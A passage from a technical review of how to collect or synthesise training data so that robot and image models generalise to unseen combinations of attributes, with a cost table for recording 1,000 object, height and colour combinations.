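| Collecting combinations | Come with the recording plan | Anything from a few dozen combinations to all of them | None | Which pairs of attributes recombine | Little, though varied demonstrations made one robot worse at clutter |
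| Simple edits, such as recolouring | None | None | Very little | Which changes keep the answer right | Small gain at 30% of batches, loss at 100% |
| Trained generator | The attributes to control | None | A second model to train and run | Which attributes to vary | Loss when generated images replace most real ones |
| Pretrained model | None | None of one's own | A larger network, often | Little | Usually a gain |

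Like the methods in the first row, separate processing paths need a label for every attribute, and they add between 6% and several hundred percent to the number of parameters. A network's size is a poor guide to how well it works. The vision transformer of Wiles and colleagues had 86 million parameters, compared with 11 million for a ResNet-18, but it was the hardest to train and did best on only one of six datasets.

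Knowledge is the one requirement in the table that is hard to reduce by spending more money. Every remedy except pretraining requires someone to say in advance which attributes vary and which of them should not affect the answer, and a wrong guess removes useful information.

### A budget for 1,000 combinations

Suppose a robot must handle ten objects at ten table heights on ten table colours, which makes 1,000 combinations. A replayed demonstration on a real two-armed robot takes 42 seconds, according to *One-Shot Real-World Demonstration Synthesis for Scalable Bimanual Manipulation* (2025). Assume ten demonstrations for each scene and two minutes for each change of one attribute. Setting up the first scene takes three changes.

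| Plan | Scenes | Attribute changes | Demonstrations | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,000 | 1,002 | 10,000 | 150 |
| Three quarters of them | 750 | at least 752 | 7,500 | 113 |
| Every pair of values once | 100 | 201 | 1,000 | 18 |
| Every object at every height, colours by editing | 100 | 102 | 1,000 | 15 |
| Stair | 28 | 30 | 280 | 4 |
| Diagonal | 10 | 30 | 100 | 2 |

The second plan is based on the share of combinations at which image networks trained from scratch passed 90% accuracy on unseen ones. In the third, each attribute's values are numbered from 0 to 9, and each pairing of object and height gets the colour whose number is the last digit of their sum. Each step to the next scene then changes two attributes, because two scenes that differed in only one would repeat a pair of values. A robot trained on 16 of 64 tasks chosen this way did as well as one trained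 on all 64, but the third plan would cover only a tenth of the grid instead of a quarter, so the same result is not certain.

The fourth plan costs slightly less and, if editing works, covers every combination. The robot records all 100 pairings of object and height on a table of one colour, and a program repaints the table in the other nine, which gives 10,000 demonstrations. Such editing is safe for colour but would fail for height, because height changes the robot's movement.

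Stair needs 28 scenes, the minimum for an additive model and about a thirty-fifth of the full grid. But its data are strongly correlated, because the three attributes advance together and are never more than one step apart. Each value occurs in at most three scenes, so a penalty that shuffles examples within a value would have almost nothing to shuffle. A network trained from scratch could also predict the object from the height. In the kitchen experiments, Stair did well only when the robot also trained on a large set of earlier demonstrations, which broke many of these correlations. The design with every pair of values avoids them, since each object occurs once at every height and once on every colour, but it takes four times as long to record.
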